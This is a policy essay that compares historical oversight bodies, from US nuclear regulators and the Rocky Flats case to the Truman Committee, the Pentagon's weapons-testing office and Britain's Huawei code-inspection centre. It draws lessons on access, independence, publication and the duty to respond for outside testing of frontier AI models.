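James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman in 1971, told the industry that the commission would no longer fight its political battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest". That did not restore trust, and the 1973 oil embargo gave Congress another reason to reorganize the AEC, because lawmakers wanted one agency to research every kind of energy. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian safety in January 1975.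 Weapons and energy research went to a second agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can inspect a civilian reactor, fine its owner and shut the reactor down. The companies it regulates pay most of its budget through compulsory fees. They cannot withhold the money or choose a friendlier regulator, so the NRC does not have to rely on their goodwill, a dependence that weakens METR and other private AI evaluators.

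The NRC is separate from the nuclear program, but the president still appoints its five commissioners, and President Trump dismissed one in June 2025. The NRC is now revising 47 regulations under one of Trump's executive orders. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked whether the agency had properly considered the combined effect on safety and independent oversight. They also supported making the rules more efficient, and their letter does not establish that the changes are unsafe. An AI regulator with the NRC's design would be exposed to the same presidential pressure.

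The 1974 Act did not give the NRC authority over the weapons plants. Their operator also remained their safety regulator.

### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant, northwest of Denver, made the plutonium cores that set off nuclear weapons. The government owned it, and Rockwell International ran it from 1975. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), the Energy Department's own history of the site, notes that contractors' profits depended on subjective performance ratings and that the government protected them from most financial risks. The department that needed the cores also rated the contractor, paid it and enforced the safety rules.

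Secrecy kept most outsiders from checking conditions inside the plant, but they could examine the land around it. After a fire at the plant in 1969, Edward Martell, a chemist in nearby Boulder, tested soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The AEC confirmed the contamination and traced much of it to drums of waste that had been leaking for years.

The Energy Department also long maintained that federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants. In 1984 a court rejected that position in a case about a Tennessee plant. Four years later Rockwell agreed to pay the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $47,500 over the Rocky Flats plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toxic Case Costs Rockwell $47,500* (1988). The EPA called the payment its first civil penalty at Rocky Flats and Rockwell's first admission that the agency had jurisdiction there, but Rockwell denied that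 the payment was a penalty.

On June 6, 1989, FBI agent Jon Lipsky went to Rocky Flats for what the staff thought was a briefing on ecoterrorism. Dozens of FBI and EPA investigators were waiting to search the plant for evidence that Rockwell and the Energy Department had illegally stored and dumped hazardous waste (Young, 2026, *FBI raids the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in 1989*).

Rockwell sued the government that September, complaining that its contract required it to dispose of waste in ways that the EPA and the Justice Department considered illegal, the Los Angeles Times reported. The company had an interest in blaming its customer, but Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which heard the evidence, accused both Rockwell and the Energy Department of conspiring to break environmental laws in "an on-going criminal enterprise". Those accusations never went to trial.

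In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. In return, prosecutors dropped the criminal case. They charged no individual Rockwell manager or government official. The fine was the second-largest ever for illegal pollution, but a House subcommittee thought prosecutors had settled too quickly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*.

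A Rockwell engineer, James Stone, had separately sued the company under the False Claims Act over its handling of waste. The government joined the suit, and a jury's verdict cost Rockwell about $4 million. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Stone was not entitled to a share of the money, because the jury had relied on a fault that arose after he left and that he did not know about firsthand. An AI engineer who warned of a general weakness could be denied a share for the same reason if the model later failed in a different way.

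The raid ended weapons production at Rocky Flats for good. Buffer points out that the sudden shutdown also left large quantities of plutonium and other hazardous material inside the plant. Regular inspections might have forced earlier and safer repairs, but for decades no outside body had the power to inspect the plant.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Nine months before the raid, Congress had created an outside body for the weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The board's technical staff have security clearances, and some work full time at the main weapons sites.

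The board's main power is to make a formal recommendation, which follows a set procedure:

1. The staff find a hazard, and the members vote to send the energy secretary a recommendation.
2. The board publishes it, apart from any classified material.
3. The secretary must publicly accept or reject it, and must produce a plan for carrying out whatever the department accepts.
4. If the secretary rejects it, the board can reaffirm it. The secretary then makes a final decision and reports to Congress.

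The board cannot fine a contractor or close a plant. In *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), an Energy Department official quotes the law's description of the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of these plants. Congress thus added an adviser but left the basic conflict of interest in place. One argument for this arrangement is that elected leaders may not want an independent board to be able to halt work on the nuclear arsenal. Another is that an adviser can raise a problem early without starting a legal fight. By the board's account, the department and its contractors cooperated fully for most of three decades.

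One recommendation shows how much the secretary's duty to answer can achieve. In 2019 the board examined the plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handles tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board worried that a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could expose workers elsewhere on the site to significant doses of radiation. It issued Recommendation 2019-2, and the department rejected it.

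The board kept following the problem, and in October 2023 it asked the department for a yearly report and briefing on its progress in upgrading safety systems and finishing related studies. The department never delivered the report due on April 4, 2026, according to the board's July report to Congress (DNFSB, 2026). After seven years, the public knows about the hazard and the department's refusal of the recommendation, which is more than outsiders knew about Rocky Flats before the raid. But the board could not compel the improvements, and without the report outsiders cannot tell how many of them the department has finished.

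### The disputes over access in 2018 and 2026

The law requires the energy secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the people, places and information it considers necessary. In Order 140.1, issued in 2018, the department claimed the right to decide what the board needed and to withhold its own draft documents.

Congress rejected this in the defense act for fiscal 2020. The secretary may now refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The act also confirmed that the board can see internal deliberations, though it cannot publish them. GAO later found that the order had wrongly tried to shift the decision from the board to the department. The board and the department signed an agreement on access in 2022.

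The board and the department stayed on good terms for about three years. The board told Congress that the department had denied none of its requests in the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025). In the first half of 2026, the department explicitly refused eight, and the board called its difficulties the most significant in its history. Many of those difficulties followed a memo of March 10, 2026, in which two senior officials told the sites not to share draft safety rules and to consult headquarters about any request that might exceed the board's authority.

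The officials had a legal argument, since the board has no authority over the safety of atomic weapons themselves and the president is entitled to some confidential advice. But as DNFSB (2026) pointed out in an April letter, they left out the law's next sentence, which gives the board any information about atomic weapons that it needs for its own work. Congress had also rejected the argument about draft documents six years earlier. It may be unclear where weapon design ends and plant safety begins, but the memo went well beyond that boundary.

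The dispute has already stopped some safety work. The board's staff were reviewing electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. On March 11 the department suspended its help with the review while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject. By July it had not announced a decision. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada.

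The board also lacks a quorum, which requires three members. Its chair retired in January 2025, leaving two members, and one of them left that October. Patricia Lee is now the only member, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). Congress inadvertently made this more likely. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the same act that protected the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired.

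The Spokesman-Review reported, citing GAO, that a board without a quorum for a year could no longer issue formal recommendations. Those recommendations are the board's only tool that obliges the secretary to answer. The White House had still not nominated enough people to fill its seats when the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) was announced for November 12. A president can therefore disable the board by leaving seats empty, without abolishing it or dismissing anyone.

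The public now sees less of the board's work too. Its staff used to publish regular reports from each site. One of these, DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), recorded the department's refusals in Nevada. By the summer the board had stopped posting them while it and the department worked out how to review them for sensitive material, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some review is reasonable at a weapons site, but it gives the department a say in when its overseer publishes.

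The department has been loosening its own rules while increasing weapons production. In August it revised 46 directives and canceled four under Project Velocity. It says it wants to judge contractors by performance instead of by whether they follow procedures. In a November letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors had written any of the new wording.

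### How the nuclear overseers score

| Overseer | Access | Independent budget and appointments | Freedom to publish | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, on civilian reactors | Good | No: the same commissioners promoted the industry | Poor at first; better on reactor applications after 1957 | Companies had to obey, but commissioners could overrule their own experts |
| Energy Department, at Rocky Flats | Complete | No: it owned the plant and needed its product | Little, because of secrecy | None to any outsider |
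| NRC, on civilian reactors | Good, with a right to inspect | Separate from the program, but the president appoints commissioners | Good | Companies must obey |
| DNFSB, as Congress designed it | Good, with cleared staff at the sites | Separate from the department, but the president appoints members | Good, except for classified and internal material | The secretary must answer but can refuse |
| DNFSB in 2026 | Eight explicit refusals in six months | One member out of five | Routine reports suspended | No reply by July to the board's April letter |

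The NRC has the best record on these tests, and it oversees the part of the nuclear industry with the fewest secrets. The DNFSB shows that an outside body can examine secret work for decades and still publish much of what it finds. But its access depended on the Energy Department's cooperation, and Congress gave it no way to enforce its rights other than bringing complaints to lawmakers.

### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

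The government owned the weapons plants, so a president or energy secretary could open them to inspectors with an order. AI developers own their laboratories, so an equivalent board for AI would need a law or a contract giving it the right to enter. Private ownership also has an advantage, because the Pentagon does not run the laboratories and has less reason than the Energy Department had to hide what happens inside them.

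Nuclear hazards are also physical, and scientists understood the main ones at the weapons plants well. Martell could find plutonium in the soil without anyone's permission, and scientists could compare measurements with accepted limits on radiation doses. A dangerous tendency in an AI model may leave no trace outside the company, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. The large reactors of about 1970 are a closer parallel to AI. Engineers were extrapolating from much smaller ones, and they disagreed about what a small test implied for a failure nobody had seen at full scale. Publishing the results and questioning experts in a hearing did more to improve the rules than the AEC's attempt to settle the issue in private.

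Most of AI developers' customers are civilians, whereas Rocky Flats produced only for the military. Researchers and foreign regulators can test a commercial model without asking the Pentagon, so an AI developer is unlikely to become as closed as a weapons plant. But they cannot freely test a version built for classified work or a model the developer keeps for internal use. For those, an overseer would need the kind of cleared staff and legal right of access that Congress gave the DNFSB, and also a way to enforce that right when the department in charge refuses.

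## Outside reviewers with access to military programs

Outside reviewers have also examined and reported on sensitive work beyond the nuclear program. A committee of US senators inspected arms production during the Second World War, and a Pentagon office has evaluated new weapons since the 1980s. A small team in Banbury, England, examined telephone equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company that the British government considered a security risk. All three found serious faults, and each eventually lost access, staff or an audience for its findings.

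### The Truman Committee

Congress approved $10 billion in defense contracts in 1940, and complaints of waste soon followed. Early in 1941 Harry Truman, a Democratic senator from Missouri, made a 10,000-mile tour of military bases. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, he found that contractors earned a fixed profit however inefficient they were, and that a few eastern corporations got a disproportionate share of the work. Truman proposed an inquiry, and the Senate created a committee to conduct it on March 1, 1941.

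A Senate resolution authorized the committee to subpoena witnesses and documents. The Senate gave it $15,000 at first and about $360,000 over three years. Neither the War Department nor its contractors had any say over its members or funding. Truman belonged to President Roosevelt's party but owed him little, since Roosevelt had supported Truman's opponent in a Democratic primary, according to Defense Media Network.

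Senior officers opposed Truman's inquiry because a similar committee had caused problems for President Lincoln during the Civil War. Truman heeded the warning and left military strategy alone. In a statement reproduced in the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, he promised "no attempt to muckrake the defense program", but said the committee would not avoid unsavory matters. The committee held over 400 hearings and issued 51 reports by 1948, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Same Issue, Different Committee*.

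Its best-known case concerned Wright Aeronautical, a part of Curtiss-Wright that made aircraft engines for the Army at Lockland, Ohio. In July 1943 the committee reported that the plant had sold the government defective engines and parts, that staff had falsified tests, and that Army inspectors had let it happen. The War Department initially played down the report, but the Army dismissed a civilian adviser over irregular inspections, and in 1944 a court-martial convicted three officers of neglect of duty.

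The Lockland case suggests that a military customer will not always be strict about safety. The Army had a strong reason to reject bad engines because its airmen would have to fly with them. But it also needed engines quickly, and its inspectors came under pressure to approve them. The senators had no production target to meet, and they could question inspectors whose superiors did not want to hear from them.

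The engine case is better evidence of the committee's value than estimates of the money it saved, because other people checked the committee's findings and acted on them. Nobody seems to have published a calculation behind the $10 billion to $15 billion in savings that admirers often cite, and any calculation would depend on a guess about what the government would otherwise have spent. A smaller figure, $250 million saved on Army training camps, has a better source. It reportedly came from General Brehon Somervell, who had run the camps' construction and disliked the inquiry, but it was still his estimate rather than an audit.

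### Why Truman left the atomic bomb alone

In June 1943 the committee's staff asked about a huge, unexplained plant near Pasco, Washington. It was the Hanford works, which would make plutonium for the atomic bomb. On June 17 Henry Stimson, the war secretary, telephoned Truman and said that the plant was part of "a very important secret development" that only two or three people in the world knew about. Truman replied, "Whenever you say that to me that's all I want to hear," and agreed at once to drop the matter.

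The committee had the legal power to insist, but Truman gave way, partly because he trusted Stimson, a Republican with a reputation for honesty. Stimson's request also fitted Truman's rule against interfering in military decisions, and a public inquiry could have alerted Germany to the project.

These were good reasons not to hold hearings, but they did not rule out all outside review. Complaints about waste at Hanford kept arriving, and in March 1944 Truman asked Stimson to let one trusted person, an Army general attached to the committee, examine the spending. Stimson refused, and called Truman a nuisance in his diary. A few congressional leaders received briefings on the bomb that year, mainly because the project needed their help to get money. Truman learned what Hanford was for only after he became president in April 1945.

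The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Congress never sent an outside reviewer, so the project's success does not show whether one would have found waste or safety problems. Truman's 1944 proposal resembled the system Congress later set up for secret programs, in which a few cleared people review them on behalf of the rest. The proposal failed because the person in charge of the project could refuse it.

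The committee weakened after Truman left it in 1944. In 1947 its Republican chairman, Owen Brewster, investigated the aircraft contracts of Howard Hughes, who also controlled the airline TWA. Hughes accused Brewster of offering to drop the inquiry if TWA merged with its competitor Pan American. Brewster denied it, but the quarrel damaged the committee's reputation for fairness. Although the committee was independent of the executive branch, its chairman was still suspected of helping a company. The committee closed in 1948, and a permanent Senate subcommittee took over its work.

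### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because many legislators did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they were eager to buy. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must tell Congress the reasons for any dismissal. The director reports directly to the defense secretary, not through the officials who run purchasing, and has a legal right to the Pentagon's test records. Congress gives the office its own line in the defense budget.

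The office that buys a weapon works with the manufacturer to run developmental tests, which check whether the weapon meets its technical specifications. The Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* describes the later operational tests as checking whether the weapon will be useful in combat. In these tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as realistic as the testers can arrange. Each armed service has a test agency, separate from its buyers, that runs the operational tests, and the law largely keeps the manufacturer's employees out of them.

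DOT&E approves the test plan in advance, observes the tests and writes its own assessment. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must tell the defense secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon proved effective. The director cannot stop production, but a secretary who goes ahead despite a bad assessment knows that Congress has read it. The office also sends Congress an annual report on the progress and problems of weapons programs (Breaking Defense, 2025).

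One of the test office's first big cases was the Sergeant York, a radar-guided antiaircraft gun mounted on a tank chassis. The Army badly wanted it because Soviet helicopters had become a serious threat to American tanks. In realistic trials in 1985, the gun did not protect friendly forces well enough. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled it that August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion, and said that the possible improvements were not worth the extra cost. Critics in Congress and the press had attacked the gun for years, so the office was only partly responsible for the cancellation, but it gave Weinberger evidence that did not come from the gun's supporters or its opponents.

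### The May 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to at most 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its staff's expertise. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge.

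Hegseth gave efficiency as the reason in the memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). An August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News article that put the cut to the office's budget at 80 percent.

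The case for reducing duplication is reasonable, since the armed services have their own test agencies and a second layer of review takes time. A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

| | Before the cuts | After the order | Latest figure |
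|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | Same |

The Pentagon restored some of the posts within months, which suggests that the Pentagon itself considered the original cut too deep. The staff cuts do not fully explain the fall in the number of programs, because the office dropped programs for several reasons.

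Hegseth's word "non-statutory" matters for AI because much of the office's work outside major acquisition programs is optional. The law requires it to oversee major programs, which are those above a high cost threshold or that the director or the defense secretary designates as major. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee classified programs outside the major category, and programs on a fast track that the Pentagon uses to field new equipment within a few years. An AI agreement with a ceiling of $200 million is far below the usual threshold for a major program, so the office has no automatic duty to test the model, however many troops use it.

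In December 2024, before the cuts, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but the public record does not show that it has since evaluated any frontier developer's model. GAO's breakdown of the office's civilian posts lists divisions for air, naval, space and land warfare and one for cyber assessments, but none for AI. Staff in any of these divisions could test a weapon that contains a model, but a general-purpose chatbot on GenAI.mil doesn't fit well in any of them. The work of the cyber division, which has nine posts, seems closest to evaluating AI models.

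The office would also struggle to handle more classified work. GAO asked whether the office needs more secure workspace for overseeing classified programs. The office keeps its digital test data in a repository run by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses.

### How Britain came to inspect Huawei's code

BT, Britain's largest telephone company, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 for equipment to rebuild its national network. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The committee, a group of parliamentarians that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, reported that officials had feared the trade and diplomatic consequences of blocking the deal.

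By 2010 Huawei was selling to other telephone companies. The government persuaded it to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where specialists would look for weaknesses in its products. The center was set up under a written agreement with the company, not a statute. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, all of whom needed the security clearance that British intelligence officers hold.

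The Intelligence and Security Committee thought this too close to "self-policing". It pointed out that Huawei did not begin releasing the code the center needed until March 2012, seven years after BT signed its contract, and that two of the five telephone companies using Huawei equipment did not use the center. It recommended that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, employ the center's staff.

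The UK government refused to use outsiders in place of Huawei employees. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), Kim Darroch, the national security adviser, argued that Huawei employees could get full access to code and engineers, while secrecy agreements between Huawei and its hundreds of suppliers would limit what outsiders could see. Dario Amodei's plan to put evaluators inside AI laboratories relies on a similar belief that people see more from the inside.

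Darroch accepted that the center needed stronger protection from the company that paid for it. GCHQ, which could already veto staff through the vetting process, would now lead the selection of senior managers. An oversight board would check the center's work and independence each year. A GCHQ official would chair it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Government-funded auditors from Ernst & Young would examine whether Huawei headquarters was interfering with the center's budget, hiring or reports.

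### The finding of limited assurance

The center had 38 staff at the end of 2018. That year they completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British telephone companies, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Some were basic errors, such as default passwords, and some old vulnerabilities remained in new versions of the products.

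The center also had trouble confirming that the source code it reviewed matched the software running on British networks. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a build process turns it into the binary files that machines run. To confirm the match, the center's staff needed to build a binary themselves and show that it was equivalent to the one Huawei shipped. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that they could not do this at a useful scale.

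The HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks to national security from Huawei's equipment. It had reached the same conclusion in its *Annual Report* of 2018, and reported that Huawei had since made no material progress. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board had not seen a detailed plan. The experts advising the board attributed the defects, which any attacker might exploit, to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state.

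The whole board, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to this report, which had no confidential annex, so the public could read the board's full assessment. Huawei had paid for specialists to search its products, and its representatives agreed to publish a description of "serious and systematic defects" in its competence. This is unusually strong evidence that a vendor can fund an evaluation without controlling the result, provided that someone else controls senior appointments and the final report. Huawei also had a commercial reason to tolerate criticism, since it wanted to show other governments that it was trustworthy.

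### What happened after 2019

The finding did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G mobile networks, Tech Monitor (2020) reported. Ministers reversed this on July 14, after the United States tightened its sanctions. They barred new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and ordered existing equipment removed by the end of 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

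The government reversed its decision partly because the sanctions threatened the inspections. The center belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list, so Huawei might no longer be able to send the center products or designs. The NCSC, GCHQ's cybersecurity arm, said that while this lasted, the government's strategy for managing the risk was "not viable". It also expected Huawei to have to redesign its products with unfamiliar chips or tools, which would make them much harder to assess. Because the government had made sales of risky equipment conditional on a working inspection plan, an overseer with no power to fine anyone had a great deal of influence.

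The center survived because Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) says that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the center reported in 2020. Huawei and its customers had also replaced or updated many circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, though about a quarter of the affected boards still needed work at the start of 2021. But the Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering, so the inspections were better at getting faults repaired than at changing how the company worked.

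The same report shows that the center's independence was fragile. Its director's control over budget and hiring depended on a letter of authority from Huawei, which expired in December 2020 before the company issued a new one. Huawei was late in meeting six of nine requests for hardware. A contractual dispute also limited the NCSC's choice of products for the center to examine. The board found that neither the lapse in the letter nor the late deliveries had harmed the center's work, but it objected strongly to the limit on the NCSC's choice.

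The reports then stopped. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, had shelved publication. The government has since closed the oversight committee and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Some of the equipment remains in use, and the public can no longer read an assessment of its condition. Less oversight may still be reasonable as the equipment disappears. Telephone companies have had a legal duty to remove it since October 2022, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024).

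### The three designs compared

| | Truman Committee | Pentagon test office | Huawei center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Subpoenas and factory visits, but not the atomic bomb project | A legal right to Pentagon test records; too few experts for some programs since 2025 | Source code and engineers, by agreement with Huawei; some deliveries late |
| Independent budget and appointment | Yes, from the War Department: the Senate controlled both | Partly: the Senate confirms the director, but the defense secretary cut the staff | Partly: Huawei paid, while GCHQ vetted staff and led senior appointments |
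| Freedom to publish | Yes, through hearings and reports | Reports to Congress, much of which the public can read | Yearly public reports until 2021, when the government stopped them |
| Duty to respond | None in law, but Congress controlled the money | The secretary must receive a verdict before full production but can reject it | None in law for Huawei, but customers and the government could stop buying |

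When these reviewers got results, they had examined the work themselves instead of relying on a summary, and their findings reached somebody who could withhold money. The Army took action over its engine inspectors because senators who voted on its budget had questioned them in public. Weinberger could still avoid paying for more Sergeant Yorks. Huawei repaired its products while British companies were deciding how much more to buy. Publication also helped because it made a bad result hard to ignore.

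Control over staff mattered more than the source of funding. Huawei paid for the most damaging technical report of the three. Congress funds the Pentagon's test office, but the office lost half its staff on the orders of the official it reports to.

The most damaging weakness was that one official close to the program could stop the scrutiny. Stimson could keep Truman's reviewer out of Hanford, Hegseth could shrink the office that judges his department's weapons, and a president can leave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board without members. The Huawei case is a weaker example, since British ministers were not selling the equipment. But they wanted fast mobile networks and were responsible for the security policy, so a critical report would have embarrassed them too.

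Formal powers alone did not prevent this. Truman could have issued a subpoena, and Congress can still restore the test office's staff by law. But the people with the power to object had to notice the problem and think it worth contesting, and when the work is secret, they may not find out until much later.

### Which of these features frontier AI testing has

Frontier AI testing already has expert reviewers with good access, both in government and at METR. But their access depends on the developer's consent, as the Huawei center's did, and no rule bars the sale of a product that fails inspection.

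The government can keep a model off the market, and the Pentagon can refuse to approve one for military systems, but neither power depends on an outside reviewer's finding. The Pentagon could change that by writing into its contracts that it will not put a model on a classified network until a body outside its purchasing offices has reported on it. Its own test office could write these reports if Congress gave it the duty and the staff.

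Testers also face the Huawei center's problem of confirming that they are examining what the customer uses, since a developer can tune a separate version for the military. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file, could help. If the tester and the Pentagon computed the same hash from their copies of the model's weights, they would know the copies matched without having to publish them. They would still have to compare the instructions and filters around the model, which can change its behavior without altering the weights. No public rule requires developers to do any of this for models on classified networks.

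American testing most clearly lacks publication. It already shares the weakness that damaged the older designs, because the administration needed no one else's agreement to remove CAISI's director or pause its reports.
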